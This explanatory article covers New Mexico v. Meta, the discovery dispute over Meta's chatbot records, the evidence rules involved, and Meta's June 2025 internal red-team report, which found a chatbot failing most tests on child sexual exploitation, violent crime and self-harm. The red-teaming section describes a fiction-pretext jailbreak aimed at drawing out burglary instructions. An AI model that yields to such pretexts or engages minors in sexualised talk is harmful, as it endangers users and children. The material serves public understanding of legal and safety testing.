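# Meta's internal chatbot safety tests as trial evidence in New Mexico v. Meta

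## What was New Mexico v. Meta about, and what is red-teaming?

*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* is a civil lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, of misleading the public about how safe its platforms are for children. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, filed it on December 5, 2023. In 2026 the state won both stages of the trial, the first before a jury and the second before a judge. Much of the evidence concerned social media, but jurors also heard about chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Some of this evidence came from Meta's own safety tests, in which testers deliberately tried to make a chatbot break its rules, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. Developers use red-teaming to find and fix faults, but New Mexico's lawyers used the results to show a jury what Meta knew.

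### The suit and its two claims

The case began with an undercover investigation in which Torrez's office created decoy accounts for invented children aged 14 and under. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reports that these accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when the supposed child had shown no interest in them. The state also alleged that Meta failed to detect a decoy account in which a fictional mother offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking. The original complaint named both Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (*Facebook parent sued by New Mexico*, Bend Bulletin, 2023), but by the time of the final judgment Meta Platforms was the only defendant.

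Meta tried several times to end the case early. It moved the suit to federal court in December 2023. After the suit returned to Santa Fe, Meta argued that the state court had no jurisdiction over it, but the court rejected that argument in June 2024. On January 12, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid denied Meta's remaining requests for dismissal and sent the case to trial, according to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*.

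The state claimed that Meta had violated the Unfair Practices Act (UPA), New Mexico's consumer protection law, and that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Both claims had to avoid being barred by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case, the complaint therefore focused on Meta's own statements and design choices, and deliberately did not treat the company as a publisher.

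Biedscheid split the trial by claim. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the decision he filed on August 6, gives the dates and his reasons. Phase 1, on the UPA, was a jury trial from February 2 to March 24, 2026. The lawyers spent the first week choosing eighteen jurors, including six alternates, and made their opening statements on February 9. Biedscheid heard Phase 2, on public nuisance, without a jury from May 4 to May 22. He kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of Phase 1 because he thought it might confuse jurors who were deciding only the UPA claim. He was free to consider Phase 1 evidence in Phase 2, and he drew on evidence from both phases for his own decision.

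### Why internal records mattered so much

The UPA prohibits deceptive trade practices. The Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins* explained that, to win, the state had to show that Meta knowingly made false or misleading statements about the safety of its platforms. Showing that the platforms were harmful was therefore not enough. Meta's statements to users are public, but evidence of what the company knew, and when, is mostly in its own files.

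The case also covered omissions. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court described the Phase 1 evidence as bearing on whether Meta's "representations or omissions" had failed to disclose the platforms' risks accurately. A company can break such a rule without lying if it knows of a serious risk and leaves it out. The jury instructions followed the same idea by having jurors count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away had they known.

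An exhibit about Instagram, rather than chatbots, shows how a company's internal tests can be used against it in court. In June 2019, Meta tested Instagram's recommendations and found that a user who followed minors' accounts would be recommended similar ones. According to the same document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who cultivate children for abuse, were teenagers. Meta presumably commissioned the work to understand a problem, but seven years later the document was an exhibit for New Mexico.

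Knowledge matters less in a public nuisance claim. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires the state to show that the defendant acted knowingly and without lawful authority, but the older common-law version (law that judges have developed case by case) does not. Under either version, the main issue is the effect on the community, which here includes schools, hospitals and police as well as the children themselves. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to stop the harm and clean it up. Meta's lawyers used the comparison of a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the existing damage, but may not demolish the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and held that Meta's platforms were like the polluting factory.

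### Meta's answer to the jury

Donald Migliori, who opened for the state, told jurors that Meta "puts profits over safety" and gave them a first look at internal documents that, he said, contradicted public assurances by Zuckerberg and other executives. Kevin Huff, for Meta, argued that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that some harmful content gets past its safeguards. Poritz quoted him as saying, "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone." Huff made the same argument about children under 13 who lie about their age to get around Meta's ban, saying that Meta was not hiding their presence.

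Huff also told the jury that about 3 billion people use Meta's platforms and that they post more than a billion pictures, comments, texts and videos on Facebook and Instagram every day, so even a very good filter will miss some. He said 40,000 employees work on safety. According to the Albuquerque Journal, he also attacked the investigation, alleging that state investigators had used a real woman's photograph, without telling her, for the account of an invented 13-year-old, and had then used the account to communicate with a suspected child predator.

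The disclosure defence is a shrewd answer to a deception claim. If Meta has told everybody that its filters sometimes fail, an internal record of a failure confirms what Meta said. But a general warning leaves out how often they fail. "Some harmful content gets through" is true of a system that misses one item in a million and of one that misses one in three, and a parent would want to know which. The argument from scale is also weaker for chatbots than for posts by strangers, because a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own software.

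Meta publishes regular reports on how common violations of its rules are, but Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that they did not adequately inform young users of the risks. Demonstrations in court also showed that the reports were hard to find. The home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section that holds them, and app users had to go through a series of menus.

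### Discovery and expert witnesses

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant records, including ones no outsider has seen. Before the trial starts, a party can demand documents, put written questions and examine witnesses under oath. A company cannot withhold a document just because it is embarrassing. It needs a recognised legal reason, such as the confidentiality of its communications with its lawyers. In January 2026 Torrez spoke of documents and testimony that his department had gathered "over more than two years of litigation". They included research, such as a May 2020 presentation on the psychology of teenagers that drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. They also included an October 2020 chat message in which an employee blamed one feature, People You May Know, for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.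 Lawyers value chat messages partly because people write them quickly and for colleagues.

A large part of an expert witness's job is to explain documents to jurors who have no background in the subject. An ordinary witness tells the jury what he or she saw and did. An expert witness may also offer opinions based on special knowledge, once the judge has accepted that the person has it. Damon McCoy, who presented the chatbot test figures for the state, testified as an expert in "social media integrity systems". (Integrity is the industry's word for keeping abuse off a platform.) He also interpreted other internal records, and told jurors that people inside Meta regarded features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like designs". His recognised field was the policing of social media, which overlaps with chatbot testing but is not the same.

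Experts in American trials appear for one side, and the other side may cross-examine them and call its own, as Meta did. Three of Meta's experts disputed that scientific studies definitively establish that social media harms mental health, but Biedscheid preferred the state's witnesses on that point.

### Red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI it means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules so that developers can fix the faults. To test a chatbot, a company usually starts by writing a content policy, which says what the chatbot may and may not produce, and dividing the possible harms into categories. For each category, testers write prompts, the messages a user would send, to try to draw out a forbidden answer. A person or another AI model then checks every answer against the policy and marks it as acceptable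 or as a violation. The failure rate is the share of attempts that end in a violation. The developers then change the system and run the test again.

Suppose the category is burglary, and the policy lets the chatbot explain how to secure a home but not how to break into someone else's. The chatbot will probably refuse a tester who bluntly asks how to break into a house. So the tester claims to be writing a crime novel and asks for a detailed description of how the villain would quietly open a patio door. The grader marks the answer as acceptable if it is a scene with no usable method, but as a violation if it lists the tools and the order in which to use them, even though the tester asked for fiction. Two graders could easily disagree about an answer that opens with a warning about the law and then mentions the weak point of a common type of lock, unless the policy covers such cases.

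Testers look for prompts that make the chatbot break its rules, rather than prompts that resemble an average day's conversation, because developers learn little from the prompts it handles well. Engineers use the resulting list of violations to decide what to fix. A lawyer with a UPA claim can use the same list as a dated record of what the company knew about its product, and compare it with what the company was telling the public at the time.

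### Meta AI Studio and the pause for teenagers

Readers also need to know about Meta AI Studio, the company's tool for making personalised chatbots, to follow the chatbot evidence. Meta began releasing it to the US public on July 29, 2024, more than seven months after New Mexico sued (Meta, 2024). The tool lets people create "AI characters" without programming. They pick a name, personality, tone and picture, and can keep the character private, share it with friends or open it to anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Early characters included a guide to dining customs abroad, a dog that offers affirmations and a talking stress ball. Instagram personalities could also build an AI version of themselves to answer messages from fans. AI Studio ran on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's language models. Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, is a separate product.

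In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (October 2025), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said teenagers could then use only a small group of these characters, on subjects like education, sports and hobbies, and not romantic ones. They promised that the following year parents would be able to block particular characters, switch off one-on-one chats with characters altogether, and see what topics their children were discussing.

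On January 23, 2026, before the parental controls for AI characters arrived, Meta added a notice to the same announcement saying that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software identified as teenagers. Both groups could still use the assistant. Oreskovic (2026) covered the decision in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* three days later, a week before the jury trial began. Meta said it was pausing access because it was preparing the new version, and it wanted the promised parental controls to apply to that version. The timing invites suspicion, but the dates alone cannot show whether the trial influenced the decision.

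Meta has not announced that teenagers may talk to its AI characters again, and there is no sign that they can. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta began showing parents the topics of their teenagers' AI queries within its apps in April 2026 and extended this to the separate Meta AI app on October 5. Parents see the past week's topics there but not the conversations. The October change concerns the assistant, not the characters. On August 10, 2026, Meta announced that people could no longer create AI Studio characters or edit existing ones because it was concentrating on products built around a newer model, Muse Spark. The existing characters remain active.

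## How did the state obtain Meta's chatbot records and get them before the jury?

New Mexico obtained Meta's chatbot records through discovery, after a court dispute in the last months before the trial. Meta argued that chatbots were irrelevant to a lawsuit about social media and that it had no time left to produce the records. It lost at a hearing on November 7, 2025. In January 2026, Meta asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, but the state's expert witness testified about them in February.

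### A lawsuit older than AI Studio

Meta had an obvious objection, because it opened AI Studio to the US public only after Torrez had sued. The state amended its complaint on January 9, 2024, while the case was in federal court, but that was still more than six months before the launch. Neither version could have accused Meta of misleading parents about a tool the public could not yet use.

But the state had framed its case broadly. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the case targets Meta's unlawful "conduct in designing and maintaining its products". Meta put its chatbots inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, so the state could treat them as a new feature of products it was already suing over. Meta also kept making statements about child safety after the chatbots arrived, including its October 2025 promise of parental controls, and the state could compare those statements with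 what the company knew.

### Meta's chatbot rules become public

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The 200-page document defined acceptable chatbot answers for the people who built and trained Meta's AI products, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Its section on users who describe themselves as children allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that the examples of acceptable answers included compliments on the body of a child as young as eight. The standards set the outer limit of what a chatbot could produce, and Meta did not necessarily consider every answer within that limit a good one.

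Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". A company representative also told Engadget that they were hypothetical examples, not actual policy. Both explanations are hard to square with Meta's approval of the document. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved it, so if the passages were an error, the people responsible for catching it had missed it.

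Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how tech companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from a platform producing it. The difference mattered in New Mexico because Section 230, one of Meta's main defences, covers only what other people post. Meta would find it harder to argue that someone else had provided its chatbot's answer.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also sought more records from Meta. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards by September 19, 2025. He also asked for the guidelines Meta gave to the people evaluating its chatbots and a list of known gaps in its safeguards. New Mexico still had to use discovery, because a senator's letter lacks the force of a court order and records that a company sends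 to the Senate do not automatically reach the parties in a state lawsuit.

### The discovery dispute

In the autumn of 2025 the state filed two motions, which Business Insider reported and Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* summarised. One alleged that Meta had refused to fully produce its internal records about chatbots. The other concerned a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who accuses the company's lawyers of interfering with research on young people's safety. Meta's lawyers had already argued, in emails the state attached to its motions, that the material was irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

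In a filing on October 10, Meta repeated that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case, and added that producing the records would be "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*. Only two months were left in fact discovery, the period for gathering documents and testimony about what happened, and the trial was less than four months away.

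Meta had a fair complaint about time if the state, which had known about AI Studio since July 2024, waited more than a year to ask for the records. To answer a demand like this, a company has to work out which employees dealt with the subject, collect their messages and files, and have lawyers check them for privilege. But the Content Risk Standards, which gave the state a much stronger reason to ask, became public only in August 2025. By Meta's own count, two months of fact discovery were left.

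Judge Biedscheid sided with the state at the November 7 hearing. Axios, which learned of the result from court documents, reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce. If Meta's account of the schedule was right, the company had about a month to produce them.

Chatbots were not an official part of the social media addiction lawsuits then heading to trial in California, and Axios did not expect the lawyers to submit evidence about them, because the claims concerned particular design features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. New Mexico had a better argument for including a new product because it had a claim about safety statements.

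The November ruling is the most likely reason the state had the June 2025 report in time for trial. This is an inference from the dates, since the New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not explain in its final decision when or how Meta handed the report over. The ruling did not guarantee that jurors would see anything Meta produced, because a judge could still exclude documents obtained in discovery from the February trial if they did not satisfy the rules of evidence.

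### The emails made public in January

On January 12, 2026, Biedscheid denied Meta's motions for summary judgment, according to the New Mexico Political Report. Meta had argued that he should decide the case without a trial because the undisputed facts allowed only one result. On January 26, a state filing that quoted Meta employees' emails and messages about chatbots became public. Reuters covered the filing the next day in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, which LexisNexis republished in full.

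The messages with known dates are from January to March 2024, after New Mexico had sued and months before AI Studio's general release. In January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

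Zuckerberg's part is harder to establish, because the filing contained nothing that he had written. Other people described his views:

- In a February message, an employee reported that he wanted to stop AI companions from having explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance.
- According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to explain its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". He also wanted adults to be able to have racier conversations.
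- In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One of them said staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not create under-18 characters for romance. Meta also told Engadget (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*) that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. It presented its recent decision to pause teenagers' access to AI characters as part of keeping its promise of parental controls.

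Stone was right that the February message records the limits he described. But those limits don't contradict the March exchange, because an executive can forbid explicit conversations with younger teenagers and still refuse to let parents turn the chatbots off. In the March exchange, the employees also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. Such chatbots are compatible with a ban on explicit material, but most parents who heard about the ban would not expect them.

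Under rule 11-106 of the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rules of Evidence*, when one side introduces part of a document, the other can insist that the jury also receive any other part, or any related document, that in fairness it should consider at the same time. If the state showed jurors a misleading extract from an email chain, Meta could use this rule to introduce the rest.

### Meta's request to keep chatbots out of the trial

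In January 2026 Meta also asked the judge to keep its AI chatbots out of the case. It did this through a motion in limine, a request made before trial to exclude something. Lawyers use these motions because an objection in the courtroom may come too late, after jurors have heard the question and guessed the answer. Rule 11-103 requires New Mexico's judges to prevent this as far as they can. The rule also gives parties a reason to seek a clear ruling early, because once a judge has ruled definitively, the losing side can raise the point on appeal without objecting again each time the subject comes up.

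Motions in limine are routine, but two legal scholars told WIRED that some of Meta's requests, including the one about chatbots, looked unusually aggressive. The breadth of the chatbot request supports their view. Meta asked Biedscheid to exclude the whole subject, two months after he had ordered the company to produce records on it. Meta could have asked him to exclude one inflammatory document, or to let the state use chatbot records only for a particular purpose.

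There is no known public record of how Biedscheid ruled on the motion, and his final decision does not mention it. The testimony went ahead. On February 12 he accepted McCoy as an expert, and on February 16 McCoy told the court that, according to internal documents, Meta had released its short-video feature Reels and its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, 2026). *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (Axios, 2026) appeared the same day. Biedscheid must therefore have denied the motion at least in part, unless Meta withdrew or narrowed it.

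Meta was still under orders to produce documents when the trial began. *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on February 9, the day of opening statements, Biedscheid ordered the company to hand over a document it had withheld as privileged.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

No public ruling explains why the June 2025 report was admissible, so the discussion here and below of how New Mexico's evidence rules apply to it is our own analysis.

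Evidence must first be relevant, a requirement that is easy to meet. Under rule 11-401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it.

Meta's knowledge of its products' risks mattered in the jury trial, and Huff's disclosure defence gave jurors a reason to compare what the company had said with what it knew. A report dated June 6, 2025 is evidence of what Meta knew about its chatbots on that day, but not of what it knew in 2023, when the state sued. It could therefore help the state only with statements and omissions from June 2025 onwards.

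If the tested product never reached the public, New Mexico would also need some evidence connecting it with the chatbots that people in the state could use, or with something Meta had told them. A brake failure in a prototype, for example, is weak evidence about the cars already on the road unless they have the same brakes. Under Rule 11-104, when the relevance of evidence depends on another fact, the judge needs only enough proof for a jury to find that fact. He need not be convinced of it himself, and he can admit the evidence on condition that the proof comes later.

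Rule 11-403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweighs its value as proof. A judge who thinks the two are about equal must therefore admit the evidence. Prejudice is "unfair" if it could lead jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as disgust. Almost all of the state's evidence was bad for Meta, but that alone is no ground for excluding any of it.

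Meta had a reasonable argument. Test results about child sexual exploitation are upsetting whatever they prove, and the subject could have distracted jurors from Facebook and Instagram. Jurors could also have mistaken the results of deliberate attempts to break a chatbot for ordinary conversations. Biedscheid took the risk of confusion seriously elsewhere in the trial, keeping most evidence of statewide harm from the jury. But a company's own record of what it knew is valuable proof in a deception case, and it is hard to replace with something less upsetting.

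A judge might, for example, admit some parts of the Content Risk Standards and exclude others. The passages on romantic conversations with children bear directly on child safety. Other passages permitted chatbots to write arguments that demean people because of their race. Rule 11-403 would justify removing these, because they would have done little to support the state's claims and would have made jurors hostile to Meta.

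A judge can also admit evidence for one purpose only. Under rule 11-105, the judge must then tell the jury about that limit if a party asks in time. Meta could have requested an instruction that jurors consider the June 2025 report only as evidence of what the company knew, not as evidence of how often children in New Mexico had received harmful answers. This would have addressed much of the concern about confusion while still letting the state use the document.

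### Why the hearsay rule does not protect a company's own report

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The June 2025 report might seem to be hearsay, since Meta's testers wrote it at work and the state wanted jurors to believe the results.

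Under Rule 11-801, a statement by a party's employee or agent is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party, provided the person made it while working for the party and about a matter within their job. A report by Meta's staff on their tests of a Meta chatbot meets these conditions. If a contractor had done the testing, the state could have argued that the contractor was Meta's agent, or that Meta had accepted the findings as true.

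An employee's statement can qualify under the rule even if it admitted nothing and did not harm the company's interests when the employee made it. Lawyers used to call these statements "admissions", but the commentary in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rules of Evidence* explains that the rule dropped the term because it caused confusion. A careful report that an engineer writes to help colleagues repair a fault can qualify, just as a statement that the company has behaved badly can.

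The rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them, so a plaintiff can introduce a company's bad test results more easily than the company can introduce its good ones. Meta could not use the rule to introduce its own report showing that a chatbot had passed its tests. It could call the engineer as a witness or use the exception for business records in rule 11-803. That exception requires that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the test, and that the company made and kept such records as a regular practice. A custodian of the records or another qualified witness must confirm this, in person or by certificate. The other side can still defeat the exception by showing that the record is untrustworthy.

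The chatbot's answers raise no separate hearsay problem. Under rule 11-801, a statement is an assertion by a person, and a chatbot is not a person. If an AI model graded the answers, the same would presumably be true of its grades. Meta could still argue that the grading was unreliable, but that would be a reason to give the results less weight or to exclude them under another rule.

The state could also argue that Meta knew of a risk because its staff had received a report warning of one, an argument that did not depend on the results being right. The hearsay rule does not apply to a document used only to prove that someone received a warning, because the document is not being used to prove that the warning was correct.

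### What McCoy could rely on

McCoy, a computer scientist from outside Meta, knew the company's tests from its documents. Rule 11-702 allowed him to give expert opinions about the tests if he was qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education and his knowledge would help the jury.

New Mexico's version of this rule is looser than the federal one. A 2000 amendment added requirements to the federal rule from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision about when judges should admit scientific testimony. New Mexico did not add them, partly because its courts and the federal courts differ on whether *Daubert* applies to experts whose knowledge is not scientific. The looser rule probably helped the state. McCoy's recognised field was social media integrity, and Meta could have objected that testing chatbots is a different skill. But under rule 11-702,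 the judge only needed to find that McCoy's experience would help jurors understand the documents.

Under Rule 11-703, an expert may base an opinion on facts that he has only been told about, even if they are inadmissible, as long as other experts in the field would reasonably rely on them. A doctor may, for example, base a diagnosis partly on a nurse's notes. The commentary on the rule warns against using an expert as a "conduit" for documents that the jury is not supposed to see. The side that calls the expert may therefore reveal otherwise inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors judge the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

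Rule 11-703 reverses the balance in rule 11-403. Under rule 11-403, a document is admitted unless its danger substantially outweighs its value, whereas under rule 11-703, an otherwise inadmissible document is excluded unless its value substantially outweighs the prejudice. A document whose value and danger are about equal would therefore pass the 11-403 test but fail the 11-703 test.

The stricter test probably did not apply to the June 2025 report, because the report was admissible in its own right as a statement by Meta's employees. If Biedscheid had granted Meta's motion, the state could have tried to introduce the results as the basis for McCoy's opinion, but it would have had to meet the stricter test and would probably have failed. In either case, Meta could use rule 11-705 on cross-examination to make McCoy disclose the facts and data behind his opinions, including how the testers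 had obtained the results.

### Does a decision not to launch count as a repair?

Rule 11-407 covers subsequent remedial measures, which are a defendant's repairs and precautions after someone has been harmed. If a shop owner mends a broken step after a customer falls on it, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the owner was at fault. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 407* quotes the federal committee's explanation for a similar rule, that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them. Courts have also applied the principle to safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees.

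In New Mexico the rule prevents a party from using such measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. A party may still use them for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a precaution was possible, if the defendant disputes that.

The June 2025 report is not a remedial measure, because a test makes nobody safer until someone acts on the results. If Meta had changed a released chatbot because of the report, rule 11-407 might have barred the state from using the change to prove fault, but the rule's wording would not have covered the report itself. The rule's purpose arguably applies to both, since a company may be less willing to test or repair its products if it fears that the tests or repairs will be used against it in court.

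A decision not to launch a product is probably outside the rule too. New Mexico's wording covers measures that would have made "an earlier injury or harm" less likely. If nobody outside the company ever used the product, the decision to hold it back came before any harm it might have done. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) supports this reading. North Dakota changed its rule in 2000 to follow a federal amendment, which clarified that the rule does not cover measures taken before the event that causes an injury.

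Withholding a new product would not have prevented harm that Meta's released chatbots had already done. Meta might reply that those chatbots had caused whatever harm the state alleged and that it withheld the new product in response, but this argument would be stronger if it had withdrawn a chatbot that people were using.

Meta would have little practical reason to invoke Rule 11-407. It would want jurors to hear that it had tested a product, found problems and kept it from the public, because this suggests care. The rule restricts using a precaution as proof of fault, but its wording does not stop a defendant from offering the same precaution as evidence of responsible behaviour.

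Two of Meta's other actions fit the rule better. Meta removed the passages about children from the Content Risk Standards in August 2025 and announced the pause in teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026. Either step, if taken sooner, could have made the earlier harmful conversations less likely. The state would have had difficulty using these steps to prove culpable conduct, but it could have cited both in reply if a Meta witness had testified that such restrictions were impractical.

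A 2002 decision listed in the annotations to *N.M. R. Evid. 11-407* creates some doubt about how far the rule reaches. In *Garcia v. Fleetwood Enterprises*, a federal court held that the rule did not apply to product liability cases. The decision is probably out of date, because New Mexico reworded its rule in 2012. According to the committee's commentary, the amended rule bars the use of subsequent remedial measures to prove a defect in a product or its design. In any event, New Mexico sued Meta for deception and public nuisance, not product liability. The rule's references to culpable conduct and the need for a warning seem broad enough to cover a claim that a company failed to tell users about a risk.

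## What did the June 2025 report say, and how did the two sides read it?

According to the June 2025 report, a Meta chatbot product failed more than half of its red-team tests in each of three categories of harm. McCoy presented the results to the jury on Monday, February 16, 2026, as those of a deployed product. Meta replied outside the courtroom that the tests were why it had never launched the product. Published accounts of the trial do not establish which side is right.

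### The three failure rates

The figures reached the public through Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, which drew on video of the testimony. It listed these failure rates from the report of June 6, 2025:

- 66.8% for "child sexual exploitation"
- 63.6% for "sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate"
- 54.8% for "suicide and self harm"

Meta had run the tests itself and measured the results against its own content policy, so it could not easily dismiss the figures as the work of a hostile critic.

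Axios also reported that McCoy said Meta's chatbots violate the company's policies almost two-thirds of the time. That fairly describes the first two rates, but the rate for suicide and self-harm is only a little over half. An overall rate would depend on how many prompts the testers used in each category, which is not public. The second category's 63.6% would count both answers that explain how to carry out an assault and answers that insult an ethnic group, and it does not show which was more common. Because these were red-team tests, none of the three rates shows how often an ordinary teenager would receive a harmful answer.

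### McCoy's role and his two opinions

McCoy is a computer scientist and professor at New York University (NYU), where he helped found a research centre on online safety, formerly called Cybersecurity for Democracy. New Mexico hired him for the case, according to *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court admitted him as an expert in social media integrity systems on February 12. He testified about addictive design the next day, a Friday, and about chatbots the following Monday.

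According to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), he had also written an earlier study of Instagram with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and Laura Edelson, his co-director at the centre, and that study came up during the trial. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *C4D and the Courts* says their research detailed where Instagram had fallen short of its promises. Béjar, a fellow of the centre, was another of the state's main witnesses.

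Meta could therefore have suggested to jurors that McCoy had made up his mind about the company long before he saw its chatbot tests. That would have done little to discredit the three percentages, which he was only reading out. It would have mattered more for anything he had to interpret, including whether the tested product had been on the market.

The first of McCoy's two opinions about the results was that, given how severe some of the conversations were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to".

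His second opinion was that red-teaming "should definitely" come before a company releases a product to the public, especially minors. This professional judgement is closer to the field in which the judge had accepted him, but it counts against Meta only if Meta released the product before testing it.

### Meta's reply and the dispute over the launch

After Axios published its story, Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who had also responded for the company over the Content Risk Standards, wrote on X that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product". He added that Meta tests its products in order to find such problems. McCoy, however, had told the court that the document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed".

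If Stone is right, no child in New Mexico talked to the tested chatbot, and the report cannot show that its answers harmed anyone. Meta would also have followed McCoy's advice to test the product before deciding whether to release it. The report would still have helped the state somewhat, by showing that Meta knew by June 2025 that one of its chatbots could fail most of these tests. Teenagers could already use other Meta chatbots by then, so the company had a good reason to run the same tests on the chatbots it had released, if it had not already done so. But the state would also have needed a link between the unreleased product and the released ones, such as a shared language model.

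If McCoy is right, the report is much more damaging. Meta AI Studio had been open to the US public for just over ten months by the date on the report. If AI Studio was the product tested, Meta tested it after releasing it, which was the wrong order by McCoy's standard. Meta would also have had the results for more than seven months before it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its "existing AI characters" (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026).

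The dates fit both accounts, because Meta already had a chatbot tool on the market and could have been testing either that tool or one it had not yet released. McCoy's other testimony that day gives his version some support. Hughes reported that McCoy criticised Meta for releasing chatbot features without proper testing. On that reading, Meta opened AI Studio in 2024 without enough testing, and the June 2025 report would then contain the results of tests it ran after the release. However, McCoy may have based that criticism on other documents.

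Neither man is an ideal source. Stone speaks for a company with an interest in the answer, and he made his statement on social media, where nobody could cross-examine him. But Meta knows whether it launched the product, and a false denial would have been risky while the state held so many of its records. McCoy was under oath and had read the document, but he had no part in Meta's decisions about what to release and knew about them only from the company's files.

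Both statements could also be true. Software engineers often use "deploy" to mean putting a program on a server where colleagues or testers can use it, which may happen long before a public launch. If McCoy meant it this way, he did not contradict Stone, though jurors would probably have understood him to mean that the public could use the product.

"Product" is also ambiguous, because the language model behind a chatbot can change while the chatbot keeps its name and personality. When Meta stopped people from creating new AI characters in August 2026, it said it was upgrading the existing ones to its latest model infrastructure. If the June 2025 testers were trying out a new model for characters that people were already using, the product could reasonably be called either public or not yet launched. Stone did not name the product or say whether Meta later released a repaired version.

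Stone's post could not have settled the matter for the jury either, because the hearsay rule would have stopped Meta from using it to prove that the company held the product back. Meta would have needed a witness who knew about the decision, an admissible internal record of it, or a concession from McCoy on cross-examination. Meta had the chance to question McCoy, and it called its own witnesses in March, but no known published account shows whether its lawyers raised the point with any of them.

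### How the press reported the figures

Axios published its first version before Stone's post and noted that Meta "did not immediately respond". The original headline was "Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own tests". According to the opening sentence, Meta had found that "its chatbots" failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. After Meta's statement, Axios changed the headline to "Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found".

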